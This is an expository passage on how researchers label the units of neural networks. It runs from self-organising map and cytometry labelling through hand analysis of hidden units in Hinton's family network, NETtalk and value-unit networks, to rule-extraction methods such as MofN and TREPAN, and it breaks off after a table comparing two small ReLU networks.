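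Another of Roiger's maps had a region labelled "gordon", with "bank", "n3jxp", "chastiti" and "intellect" as its next labels (the program had cut words down to their stems). The labels came from the signature of Gordon Banks, who posted often in the medical newsgroup and ended his messages with a saying about scepticism being the chastity of the intellect. The label "gordon" is useless to someone looking for medical advice, but it accurately describes what those postings had in common. Roiger later edited the map by hand for presentation and wrote "medicine" over the area where the medical postings lie. The new name is more helpful, but it no longer shows that part of the area formed around one person's signature.

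Choosing the variable with the smallest error can fail for regions as it can for units. When Roiger divided a map of iris flowers into three regions, all three got the same variable as their first label. The flowers within each region had similar values for it, but the values differed between regions, so the label became informative only once the map displayed those values.

Lagus and Kaski's method for text maps, which Roiger also describes, is designed to find distinctive words directly. A good keyword should be prominent in the region compared with the region's other words and with its own use in the whole collection. The calculation leaves out the area immediately around the region, because neighbouring units often cover related topics and a word's use there shouldn't count against it.

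A rough version of this comparison changes the ranking for the hen, duck and goose. All three have feathers, but so do four of the other 13 animals in the table. The duck and goose are the only animals that swim, so "swim" is more distinctive than "feathers", even though it is wrong about the hen. Someone choosing a label has to decide whether it is worse to cover inputs that belong elsewhere or to miss inputs that belong to the unit.

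### Testing class names on new inputs

Word lists are hard to score, because people may disagree about whether a list fits. Class names are easier: a new input either belongs to the class named on its winning unit or does not. Van Heerden, who also needed labelled maps for extracting rules, compared three ways of assigning class names:

- **Majority per unit.** Each unit takes the most common class among the inputs it wins. A unit that wins nothing stays blank.
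- **Majority per region.** A clustering algorithm groups the units first, and every unit in a group takes the group's most common class. The experiment tried two algorithms, Ward and k-means.
- **Nearest input.** Each unit takes the class of the input closest to its prototype, even if another unit wins that input. No unit stays blank.

The test used six standard datasets and 30 divisions of each into training and test cases. A test case counted as an error if its winning unit had the wrong class or none. These are the average error rates, with the share of units that the majority-per-unit method left blank:

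| Dataset | Majority per unit | Per region, Ward | Per region, k-means | Nearest input | Blank units, majority per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.0% | 18.0% | 21.3% | 3.3% | 19.5% |
| Ionosphere | 11.5% | 8.2% | 9.4% | 15.2% | 3.8% |
| Monk's problem 1 | 20.0% | 27.6% | 33.6% | 31.7% | 43.5% |
| Monk's problem 2 | 20.2% | 29.5% | 32.4% | 29.8% | 49.8% |
| Monk's problem 3 | 26.4% | 28.3% | 27.6% | 27.6% | 32.7% |
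| Pima diabetes | 26.1% | 24.9% | 25.2% | 29.5% | 3.3% |

Taking the majority per unit was significantly better than every other method on the first two monk's problems, and better than both region methods on the iris data. No method significantly outperformed it on any dataset. The absolute error rates are probably too low, because van Heerden tried 512 settings for each method and dataset and kept the one with the lowest test error. All the methods had this advantage, so it affects the comparison between them less.

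Unlabelled units did little harm. On the second monk's problem, about half the units had no label, but only 0.7% of the test cases mapped to one of them. A unit that is not the closest match for any training input is seldom the closest match for a new one. The nearest-input method gives each of these units the class of a single input, which may be far from the unit's prototype. Van Heerden suggests this as one reason for the method's higher error rates.

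Region labels lose detail when a region contains more than one class. On an example map of the iris data, the Ward algorithm found two groups of units, one for the species *Iris setosa* and one for *versicolor* and *virginica* together. The whole second group was labelled *virginica*, so *versicolor* did not appear on the map. Labelling each unit separately kept all three species.

Van Heerden recommends labelling each unit by the majority label of its inputs when the map will classify new cases, and by the label of the nearest input when people will look at the map, because a half-blank map is hard to read. There is a case for keeping the blanks visible, at least as a shade of colour, because they show which parts of the map have no inputs mapped to them.

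### Checking prototypes against written definitions

If experts can define their concepts precisely, a program can check each prototype against the definitions. Chahdi, Grozavu and colleagues, in *Towards Ontology Reasoning for Topological Cluster Labeling*, store the definitions in an ontology, a formal description of concepts and their properties that logic software can apply. Under one definition, a pixel in a satellite image is water if its value in a certain infrared band is below 0.05 and its vegetation index is below 0.01, or if the two values are below 0.11 and 0.001 respectively. The software treats each prototype as a pixel and finds the most specific concept it fits.

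This names units in the expert's vocabulary rather than the terms used in the data, and changing a definition changes the labels without retraining the map. It is also much quicker than checking every input. A map of 20 by 20 units reduced a satellite image of part of the Amazon from hundreds of thousands of pixels to 400 prototypes.

The method correctly labelled 61 of 66 prototypes on a dataset of 178 wines and 76% of the 400 prototypes on the satellite image. The satellite map had a purity of 98.45%, meaning that nearly every pixel shared a unit with pixels of its own class. Most of the units without a correct label must therefore have contained almost entirely water or almost entirely vegetation. The definitions seem to have failed on these units, so high purity doesn't guarantee correct labels even when experts write the definitions.

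### Naming cell types by hand

Immunologists routinely label map units. Cytometry measures proteins on individual cells, and a popular program called FlowSOM trains a self-organising map on the measurements. Each unit then represents a group of similar cells, and a specialist decides what type they are. To help, FlowSOM can draw a star chart of the protein levels at each unit, as *Mass Cytometry for the Assessment of Immune Reconstitution* describes.

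In *Cyclone*, Patel, Jaszczak and colleagues (2023) tested how reliable such names are. They measured 42 proteins on blood cells from 17 people and trained a map of 6 by 6 units. Two expert immunologists independently named all 36 units from the protein levels. A third expert classified the cells by gating, the traditional method of drawing boundaries around groups of cells on plots of the measurements. The researchers then compared each cell's type according to its unit's name with its type according to gating.

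The names matched the gating well for broad types, such as CD4 T cells, and less well for finer ones. Patel and colleagues give two reasons for the errors. Some rare types, including the cells that secrete antibodies, shared units with other types, so no name could have been right for every cell in the unit. Other types differ by a protein whose level varies continuously, so there is no obvious place to draw a boundary. But the map separated some cells that the third expert's gating scheme had left out, such as T cells with neither the CD4 nor the CD8 protein.

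Merging units into groups saves naming effort but makes each name less exact, as it did in van Heerden's experiment. *A Computational Pipeline for the Diagnosis of CVID Patients* reports that the average purity of FlowSOM units against manual labels was 0.94 for single units and 0.78 for groups in one set of measurements, and 0.82 and 0.73 in a second set.

Labelling takes a lot of work even when units are merged into groups. *Long COVID*, a study of fatigue after infection, first sorted 30 groups of units by eye into four main cell types. It then clustered these types again and merged and named at least 160 further groups. One early group carried markers of T cells, B cells and myeloid cells, so the study called it "Other cells" and left it out of the analysis, which was more careful than giving it a specific cell type.

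Recent studies still name groups of units by hand, some with automatic help. *A preinvasive regulatory T cell axis for lung cancer interception* trained a map of 100 units, grouped them by algorithm, and then named and merged the groups manually. *Myelodysplastic neoplasms dissected into indolent, leukaemic and unfavourable subtypes by computational clustering* labelled each of 25 cell populations twice, once with a program that scores which markers are enriched and once by having people inspect plots. A recent review, *Navigating the Landscape of Cytometry-Based Single-Cell Proteomics*, covers tools that look up markers in databases of known cell types. One of them, ScType, reached up to 98.6% accuracy, but its developers optimised it for gene-activity data rather than for the proteins that cytometry measures.

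Part of the disagreement over fine cell types may come from the gating. In *Age Distribution of Multiple Functionally Relevant Subsets of CD4+ T Cells*, two experts gated the same data and agreed closely on 11 of 13 major populations, but on only 44% of the finer subsets they compared. The researchers attributed the disagreement mainly to one expert's inexperience. But when the other expert later repeated the analysis, the two sets of results agreed for 12 of the 13 major populations and only 49 of 76 finer ones. When a unit's name differs from the gating on a fine distinction, it is hard to tell which is wrong.

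## Reading the hidden units of small networks by hand

An immunologist can recognise a cell type in a map unit's prototype because the prototype looks like a cell's measurements. A hidden neuron in a perceptron has a weight for each input instead of a prototype, and these weights show which inputs raise or lower its activation. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers nevertheless worked out by hand what some of these neurons did, in networks with one to a few hundred hidden units.

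### Two families and thirty hidden units

Hinton's family-relationships network learned two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relations, such as father, wife and niece, connect the people. Given a person and a relation, the network should switch on the output unit of everyone who fits. For Colin and "aunt", it should switch on the units for his two aunts. The trees supply answers for 104 pairs of person and relation. Hinton trained the network on 100 of these and kept four for testing.

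Each of the 24 people has one input unit, and so does each relation. The people feed into six hidden units and the relations into another six. Both sets of six feed a central layer of twelve, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds the 24 outputs. That makes 30 hidden units. In the input code, all people are equally different from one another, so if the network groups Colin with anyone, it learned to do so from the facts.

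This input code also makes the first six units unusually easy to read. Only one person's input unit is on at a time, with the value 1. For person $p$, the weighted sum at hidden unit $j$ therefore reduces to a single weight:

$$x_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, y_i = w_{jp},$$

plus a bias that is the same for everyone. A unit's 24 weights are thus a complete list of how it responds to the only 24 people the network can ever receive. Hinton drew them as rectangles, white for positive and black for negative, with a larger area for a larger weight. The English people are in the top row of each unit's diagram and their Italian counterparts are directly below.

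If the two rows differ, the unit's activation depends on nationality. Unit 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians, while the activations of most other units don't depend on nationality. Unit 2 encodes which of three generations the person belongs to, with an intermediate activation for the middle one. Unit 6 encodes the branch of the family. The training facts don't include generations or branches, but both help to predict the answers. For example, a husband belongs to the same generation as his wife, and a father belongs to the one before his child's.

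The network's behaviour gives some support to these readings. On all four test facts, it also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other tree, which makes sense if most of the units ignore nationality.

None of the six units encodes the person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. The likely reason is that the relation already determines the sex of the answer. An aunt is female whether the question is about Colin or his sister Charlotte. One of the six relation units only predicts the answer's sex. If the facts had included "spouse", the first person's sex would have helped narrow down the answer, and a unit would probably have learned to represent it.

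Hinton also changed the training to make the diagrams easier to read. After every update, the program shrank each weight by 0.2%, a technique called weight decay. Weights that do little to reduce the error shrink towards zero, and the others settle where error correction balances the decay, so a weight's size indicates how useful it is. Without decay, the network needed 573 sweeps through the training facts to reach a negligible error. The diagrams show the weights after 1,500 sweeps with decay.

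Decay has a side effect that matters for labelling. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, and

$$\left(\tfrac{w}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{w}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{w^2}{2} < w^2,$$

so two units that each do half of a job cost less than one unit that does all of it. The same label may then fit both units, and neither does the whole job alone.

Even in this small network, Hinton gave a meaning to only four of the 30 hidden units. He doesn't discuss units 3, 4 and 5, and he describes one of the six relation units. The other 18 hidden units receive their inputs from unnamed units, so their weights can't be read in the same way.

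### Clustering patterns of activity

NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, had 18,629 weights, which made it harder to interpret by reading them. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) analysed a version with 80 hidden units. It received seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. For each letter of each word, they displayed the activation of every hidden unit. About 20% of the units were highly active for any one input, and most of the rest were nearly inactive. A few units had a clear meaning, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity.

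Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore looked for meaning in the pattern across all 80 units. They took each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat", and averaged each hidden unit's activation over all occurrences of that pairing. This gave 79 lists of 80 numbers, one for each pairing. A clustering program then joined the most similar lists into groups, and similar groups into larger ones, until it had a single tree. The largest division separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Within that division, the program grouped the vowels mainly by letter and the consonants more by sound.

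A cluster's label describes inputs that produce similar activity, and no single unit has to distinguish those inputs from others. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* found that the vowels were further grouped by tongue height and by where in the mouth the sound is made. NETtalk's mistakes supported this interpretation, because the vowels it confused were similar in these respects. However, much of this information turned out to be present in the vowels' spellings, so the network had less to learn than it first seemed.

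Clusters can also misrepresent what a network has learned. Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, trained a similar network with 300 hidden units on 2,998 one-syllable words, all of which it learned to pronounce. Clustering its hidden activity grouped "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint". Someone relying on the clusters would wrongly conclude that the network had learned the spelling rule and missed the exceptions. The clusters are misleading because ordinary distance counts every hidden unit equally, whereas the output weights make some differences in activity affect the output far more than others.

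Bullinaria then looked for a direction in the space of hidden activity that would separate long "i" sounds from short ones. With 160 examples, a standard statistical method separated them perfectly. It also perfectly separated two groups to which Bullinaria had assigned the examples at random, because 300 units provide enough dimensions to separate almost any 160 points, however they are grouped. With all 511 examples, the separation score was 0.98 for the real groups and 0.61 for random ones, but the direction still failed on new words that the network pronounced correctly. The network's own output weights for the two sounds gave a reliable separation. Repeating the analysis with random groups is a simple control for any claim to have found a concept in a network's activity.

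Gorman and Sejnowski took the weights into account in their 1988 study of a sonar network. The network used the energy in 60 frequency bands to distinguish a metal cylinder's echoes from a rock's. The researchers multiplied each input by its weight to a hidden unit, which shows how much that input drives the unit on a particular echo, and clustered the results. They could then relate individual units to features of the signal. The inputs are known frequency bands, but naming the features takes someone who knows how echoes differ. Three trained people classified between 88% and 97% of the echoes correctly, so this expertise existed.

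### How much a unit contributes

The same idea applies to the other side of a hidden unit. A strongly active unit has little effect if its outgoing weight is small, and a large weight has little effect if the unit is hardly active. Sanger's contribution analysis, from 1989, multiplies the two. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, write the contribution of unit $j$ to output $k$ on input $i$ as

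$$c_{ijk} = w_{jk}\, a_{ij}\, s_{ik},$$

where $w_{jk}$ is the outgoing weight, $a_{ij}$ is the activation, and $s_{ik}$ is $+1$ if the output should be high and $-1$ if it should be low. A positive contribution therefore pushes the output towards the right answer. Suppose one unit has an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 0.2, and another has an activation of 0.3 and a weight of 4. The first is three times as active, but it contributes 0.18 and the second contributes 1.2.

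Sanger calculated contributions for a small version of NETtalk, for every combination of hidden unit, output and input. The numbers for one hidden unit show which outputs it contributes to, and the numbers for one output show which hidden units contribute to it. Because either set is large, Sanger used principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of numbers that account for most of the variation.

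One of Shultz and Elman's tasks shows how this can correct a plausible label. Their networks received two digits and a third number, and had to classify the sum of the digits as greater than, less than or equal to the third number. The hidden unit mainly distinguished equal from unequal, although it would be natural to guess that it adds the digits. The addition needed no hidden unit, because every unit sums its inputs and these networks also have direct connections from the inputs to the outputs.

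Contributions also have a weakness, because the factor $s_{ik}$ comes from the correct answer, which the network doesn't have when it responds to an input. Shultz and Elman concluded that this factor obscured part of the networks' solution on a harder task, telling apart two interlocking spirals. They suggest that leaving it out may sometimes be useful, although the contributions would then no longer show which units help and which hinder.

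Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, asked instead what happens when a unit is missing. They complained that anyone who looks inside a network sees only "a big pile of goo", and wanted a measure of each unit's importance. They define the relevance of unit $i$ as

$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i},$$

where $E$ is the error on the training set. Large outgoing weights are a poor substitute for this measure. Their effects may cancel out, or reach units that are already as active as they can be. The unit's activation may also hardly vary, in which case a constant could replace it.

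Measuring relevance directly requires a run through the whole training set for every unit. To save time, Mozer and Smolensky multiply each unit's output by a coefficient $\alpha_i$, which is 1 for a normal unit and 0 for a missing one. Then

$$\rho_i = E_{\alpha_i=0} - E_{\alpha_i=1} \approx -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i=1}.$$

The approximation assumes that the error changes linearly as the unit is gradually removed. A single backward pass, much like the one used in training, gives the value for every unit.

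Mozer and Smolensky tested their relevance estimate on a task with a rule and an exception. The output should be on when inputs A and B are both on, and also when all four inputs, A to D, are off. In a network with two hidden units, one comes to respond to the rule and the other to the exception. Over 100 training runs, the estimated relevance averaged 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. However, the ranking depended on the error measure. With squared error, the exception unit scored slightly higher, at 0.033 against 0.029 for the rule unit. Squared error almost vanishes for cases the network has learned well, and the network learns the exception last, so that one case dominated the calculation.

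Another of their experiments shows that weight diagrams can mislead. Only input A was needed for the right answer, but B and C were partly correlated with it. The network gave the three inputs average weights of 3.15, 1.23 and 0.83, although B and C had almost no relevance. A reader labelling the hidden unit from the diagram would have listed all three inputs.

Relevance can be used to choose which units to label, but not to decide what the labels should be. A unit can also have low relevance because other units do the same job, and Mozer and Smolensky often found that a network still met its target after losing a hidden unit. Bullinaria used another simple model to measure how this redundancy depends on network size. In the smallest networks that could do the task, every input depended on at least one contribution whose removal would reverse an output. In networks with more than about 150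 hidden units, no input did. Such redundancy also complicates ablation in language models.

### Bands of activation

Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues found a way to read hidden units that respond to several different things. It uses networks of value units, whose activation is highest when the weighted sum $x$ has one particular value $\mu$ and falls away on both sides, along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve:

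$$a = e^{-c(x-\mu)^2}.$$

An ordinary neuron responds more strongly the larger its sum. A value unit responds only to a narrow range of sums.

After training, the investigator runs every training input through the network and records each hidden unit's activations. Each unit gets its own plot, with one dot per input. A dot's horizontal position shows the activation, and its height is random so that the dots don't cover one another. The dots often fall into separate vertical bands in value units, but they usually didn't in the ordinary networks that Berkeley and colleagues examined.

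The last step is to find what the inputs in each band have in common. Berkeley, in *What the #\$\*%! is a Subsymbol?*, distinguishes two kinds of "definite feature". Either an input variable has the same value throughout the band, or two variables are perfectly correlated within it, so they are always equal or always opposite.

Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, applied the method to a network with four hidden units that had learned to classify 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms as edible or not. Each description lists 21 features. One of the bands, band H of hidden unit 2, contains only mushrooms with:

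- free gills of narrow size
- a tapering stalk, silky or smooth, and pink or white
- a white veil and one ring
- if bruised, an almond or anise smell, crowded gills and a hanging ring
- if not bruised, a foul or musty smell, close gills and a short-lived ring

The full description continues with the colour of the spores and the habitat. It is accurate for every mushroom in the band but too long to use as a label, and this level of detail was typical. The band doesn't correspond to "edible" or "poisonous" either. In these data, mushrooms that smell of almond or anise are edible, and those with a foul or musty smell are not.

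The network classifies mushrooms correctly by combining bands. For 4,064 of the 4,208 edible mushrooms, all four hidden units are in their lowest band, and the network classifies these mushrooms as edible because no unit has responded to a sign of poison. Classifying the other 144 correctly depends on a second unit. A mushroom in band H of unit 2 is edible if it is also in band C of unit 0, where every mushroom smells of almond or anise.

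Some units are much simpler. The two upper bands of unit 1 contain only foul-smelling mushrooms, so "foul smell" is a good label for its activity. But definite features, like LabelSOM's labels for map units, need not be distinctive. Free gills and a white veil, for instance, characterise band H of unit 2 and also two bands of unit 3. A unit also may not use a feature that the mushrooms in a band share, since that feature may just accompany one that it does use. The unit's weights could help to show which features it uses.

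### Whether a single unit has a meaning

The banding method became evidence in an argument about what neural networks are. Smolensky had proposed in 1988 that the activity of a single hidden unit is a "subsymbol". A conventional program can represent a concept such as "coffee" with one symbol, but he argued that a network needs many subsymbols to do so, which it combines by numerical calculation. On this view, asking what one unit means is usually a mistake, because its contribution depends on the activity of the other units.

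Berkeley replied with a network that judged 576 simple logical arguments. It had ten hidden value units, and unit 8 had three bands of 192 arguments each:

| Band of unit 8 | Average activation | Connective in every argument |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | or |
| B | 0.11 | if ... then |
| C | 0.82 | not both ... and |

Unit 8's activation identifies the connective exactly. Berkeley argued that if a symbol is anything that stands for something, then these activations are symbols, and the gap between symbols and subsymbols is smaller than people had supposed. Someone who looked only at strong responses would call unit 8 a detector of "not both" and miss the difference between 0.03 and 0.11.

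Berkeley also found that all valid arguments of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B" produced the same combination of bands across the ten units. The definite features of those bands nearly matched the textbook rule. The network's version lacked the condition that B must be negated in both places or in neither, because the limited set of training arguments made it unnecessary.

But Berkeley acknowledged that unit 8 was not typical. Unit 3 had a band of 456 arguments with nothing definite in common, and two smaller bands with complicated conditions. Berkeley also noted that some philosophers and scientists require symbols to be combinable, like words in a sentence, and these activations don't meet that requirement.

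Dawson, who had helped to develop the banding method, disagreed with Berkeley's conclusion. In *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, Piercey and Dawson (1999) argued that bands with a simple meaning are rare, and that networks don't combine even these bands the way a program combines symbols. Their example was a network with six hidden value units, trained on a variant of Hinton's task with six families and 312 questions.

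Most bands in this network had either-or descriptions. Asked who Victoria's father is, the network puts four of its units into these bands:

- **Unit 1:** the answer is not an aunt or an uncle.
- **Unit 2:** the answer is a parent of Victoria, or of the woman in the same position in another family.
- **Unit 3:** the answer is a parent of someone in Victoria's position, or the husband or wife of a certain person in the oldest generation.
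- **Unit 5:** the answer is male.

Only one position in the family tree, that of Victoria's father, fits all four. If the question is about her mother, unit 5 moves to a different band and the others stay the same. Piercey and Dawson call this coarse coding, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart had described earlier.

The remaining two units identify the family, and their labels are simple. One band of unit 4 contains only questions about family 5. But Piercey and Dawson argue that unit 4 could not produce the right family at the output without unit 0, because the outputs need both. So the label "family 5" correctly describes the inputs in that band, but it overstates what the unit can do by itself.

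Both sides accept that some bands have clear descriptions, and much of their remaining disagreement depends on how one defines a symbol. Piercey and Dawson make the more useful point for labelling, because a person who has named every band still has to work out how the network combines them. Their network also qualifies the idea that a single unit's meaning is unintelligible. The "male" band of unit 5 contains the questions about nephews, uncles, brothers, fathers, sons and husbands. Like one of Hinton's relation units, it represents the sex of the person who is the answer, not of the person in the question.

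### What made hand labelling possible

All these networks were small enough for someone to inspect every hidden unit, or had been summarised enough to make that practical. Their inputs, such as letters, relations and mushroom features, already had names. The investigators also understood the task well enough to recognise a unit that represented a generation or a logical connective. They might have mistaken a unit that represented an unfamiliar distinction for noise.

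*Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music*, a later book by Dawson, describes these conditions as deliberate choices. Dawson picked musical tasks with known answers, used simple input codes, and looked for the smallest network that could learn each task. Even with familiar inputs, the networks could learn unfamiliar concepts. In networks that classified chords, some hidden units had the same weight for C, D, E, F♯, G♯ and A♯, so these notes had the same effect on those units. Conventional music theory does not treat the six notes as equivalent, but a reader who knows the note names can still describe the group.

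Small networks also make false discoveries less likely. After reducing the reading network from 300 hidden units to 30, Bullinaria could no longer find a direction that separated randomly chosen groups of words.

A unit's label may not hold after the network is retrained. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained NETtalk three times from different random weights, and the final weights were completely different. They could not find units with the same function in different networks, so the label "vowel unit" applied to only one network. Clustering still produced the same main groups each time, including the division between vowels and consonants, with some differences in detail.

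Shultz and Elman found much the same with three networks for each of their tasks. The number of hidden units and their roles varied, but the networks drew the same main distinctions between inputs. In Mozer and Smolensky's rule-and-exception task, by contrast, the same two roles appeared reliably over 100 runs. That network had only two hidden units for two jobs, so training had few other ways to divide the work.

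## Replacing hidden units with extracted rules and trees

A program can describe a hidden unit with a readable rule for when the unit is active, instead of with a word. Researchers have worked on this approach, called rule extraction, since the late 1980s. *Bern2Edge* (2026) divides the methods into two families. Decompositional methods use the network's internals to write rules for its hidden units. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules or a tree to its outputs, so the result need not mention the hidden units.

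### A rule for one unit

Consider a unit with three binary inputs, A, B and C. Each has a weight of 2, and the unit's threshold is 3, so it is on when

$$2A + 2B + 2C > 3.$$

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) compares two ways to turn such a unit into rules. The older one, SUBSET, searches for sets of inputs that are enough to exceed the threshold. No single input is enough, because each contributes only 2. Any pair contributes 4, which is enough, so SUBSET produces three rules: "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C". These rules also cover the case where all three inputs are present.

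Their own method, MofN, starts by grouping inputs with similar weights. Here all three inputs form one group, so only the number of active inputs matters:

| Active inputs | Weighted sum | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Off |
| 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 4 | On |
| 3 | 6 | On |

The rule is therefore "at least two of A, B and C".

Weights from real training are less tidy, so MofN replaces the weights in each group with their average and deletes groups that make no difference to the unit's output. In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, a unit has three inputs with weights of about 6.1 and four with weights of about 1.1. One strong input and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, while two strong inputs add up to 12.2. If the threshold lies between these totals, the weak inputs never change whether the unit activates, and the rule is again "at least two of three". MofN then retrains the thresholds to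 compensate for the changes and simplifies the rules where it can.

These rules treat every activation as 0 or 1, but an ordinary neuron's activation can fall in between. In the first example, two active inputs bring the sum to 1 above the threshold, and the logistic function gives an activation of 0.73. With one active input, the activation is 0.27. Towell and Shavlik make the curve at least five times steeper when they retrain the thresholds, which moves these values to 0.99 and 0.01. The assumption can also fail when inputs come from other hidden units. Two inputs at 0.7 would both count as on, but they contribute only 2.8, which is below the threshold, so the unit would stay off.

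Furukawa and Zhao (2017), in *Interpreting Multilayer Perceptrons Using 3-Valued Activation Function*, train a network with one hidden layer and round each hidden activation to −1 (false), 0 (unknown) or 1 (true). They then retrain the output layer, add hidden neurons if necessary, and learn a decision tree from the rounded activations. The tree explains the output in terms of the hidden neurons, so someone still has to find out what makes each neuron true. It also describes the altered network, whose outputs may differ from those of the original.

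Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on networks that recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. They built the networks from published biological rules, with a unit for each intermediate concept, and then trained them on examples. The units kept the biologists' names, such as "minus 10" for a site where a protein binds to the DNA, so Towell and Shavlik had to assume that training did not change the units' meanings much.

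On average, SUBSET extracted 322 rules from a promoter network. MofN turned one network of about 3,000 connections into nine rules, which Towell and Shavlik call "somewhat murky". For example, one rule for "minus 10" compares the DNA with three patterns. Each match adds 3.8 points for the first pattern, adds 3.0 for the second, and subtracts 3.0 for the third. The total must exceed 10 for the rule to apply. Still, the rules showed that the network had learned to ignore "conformation", a concept from the original rules that describes the twist of the DNA.

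### Rules for units in deep networks

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, looked for "at least M of N" rules for single neurons in much larger networks. Their program first chooses the activation above which a neuron counts as on, picking the value that gives the most information about the network's prediction. It does the same for the neuron's inputs, this time using information about the neuron. It then searches for the rule $R$ with the lowest value of

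$$L(R) = E(R) + \beta\, C(R),$$

where $E$ is the share of cases in which the rule and the neuron disagree, $C$ is the rule's complexity, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for complexity. To measure complexity, they count the conditions the rule would need if it were a list of ordinary "and" rules, then take the logarithm and rescale it. "At least two of three" needs three rules with two conditions each, so it counts as six.

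For a first-layer neuron in a network that classifies pictures of clothing, raising the penalty gave three different rules:

| Rule | Conditions when written out | Error |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 0.025% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 12 | 0.043% |
| A single condition | 1 | 0.13% |

Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule for the inner layers that was both simple and accurate, and they suggest that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic. In the final layer, however, rules that used as few as 3 of the 128 input units often reached over 99% accuracy. But those inputs are themselves hidden units, so a short rule is only as clear as the descriptions of the units it uses.

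Extracting rules for every layer would connect the final layer to the named inputs. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) uses C5.0, a successor to Quinlan's ID3, to learn rules for conditions such as "neuron 0 in layer 2 is at most −0.372" from the activations in the layer below. Odense and d'Avila Garcez warn that such hierarchies of rules quickly become too complex to understand unless every rule is extremely simple.

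### Imitating the network without its units

The usual test of extracted rules is fidelity, the share of inputs on which they give the same answer as the network. For rules $R$, a network $N$ and a set of test inputs $I$,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{x \in I} \mathbf{1}[R(x) = N(x)],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. Accuracy compares answers with the truth instead. A faithful copy of a bad network should make the same mistakes as the network.

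MofN's rules often failed to reproduce the network's mistakes. Towell and Shavlik trained networks to find splice junctions, the borders between DNA that a cell keeps and DNA that it cuts out when making a protein. The rules agreed with these networks on 93% of the training examples, but agreement was 95% when the network was right and 31% when it was wrong. For promoters, agreement was 10% when the network was wrong. Towell and Shavlik think extraction removes connections that had fitted accidents of the training data. That helps if the aim is a better classifier, but the low agreement on errors is a serious weakness for someone who wants to know why the network makes mistakes.

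*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, presents TREPAN, a program that fits a decision tree to a network's outputs. The network first classifies all the training examples. TREPAN then grows the tree from the root, considering at least 1,000 examples at each node before choosing a test. If too few training examples reach a node, it generates artificial ones that satisfy all the tests on the path to that node, and the network classifies them. Generating examples avoids the shortage of data that makes deep nodes unreliable in ordinary trees. A test can require that at least m of n conditions hold.

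TREPAN next expands the node $n$ with the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the node. A node that receives 20% of the cases and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.02. One that receives 5% and agrees on half scores 0.025, so it comes first. In the experiments, growth stopped at 15 internal nodes if it had not stopped earlier.

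Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with trees that C4.5, another successor to ID3, learned directly from the data:

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 | Internal nodes, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
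| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were smaller and more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, although the difference in accuracy was not significant on the promoters dataset. On that dataset, the tree was three percentage points less accurate than the network but disagreed with it on about one case in seven. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two models decide in the same way. TREPAN's artificial examples are another possible source of error, because it draws each variable's value separately and can combine values that never occur together in real data.

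A rule that agrees with the network on test examples may still have exceptions on other inputs. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) treats whether a given rule holds for a given network as a formal decision problem.

### Perfect fidelity, wrong units

Craven and Shavlik point out that TREPAN would also work on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares a new case with stored examples and has no hidden neurons. A tree that matches a model's answers therefore can't be evidence of what the model's hidden neurons do.

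Two small networks make this concrete. Their hidden neurons are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, the kind that turns negative totals into 0. Both networks output 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1:

$$\text{Network A:}\quad h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\quad y = h_1 + h_2$$

$$\text{Network B:}\quad h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),\quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),\quad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

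| $x_1$, $x_2$ | Output of both | $h_1$, $h_2$ in A | $h_1$, $h_2$ in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

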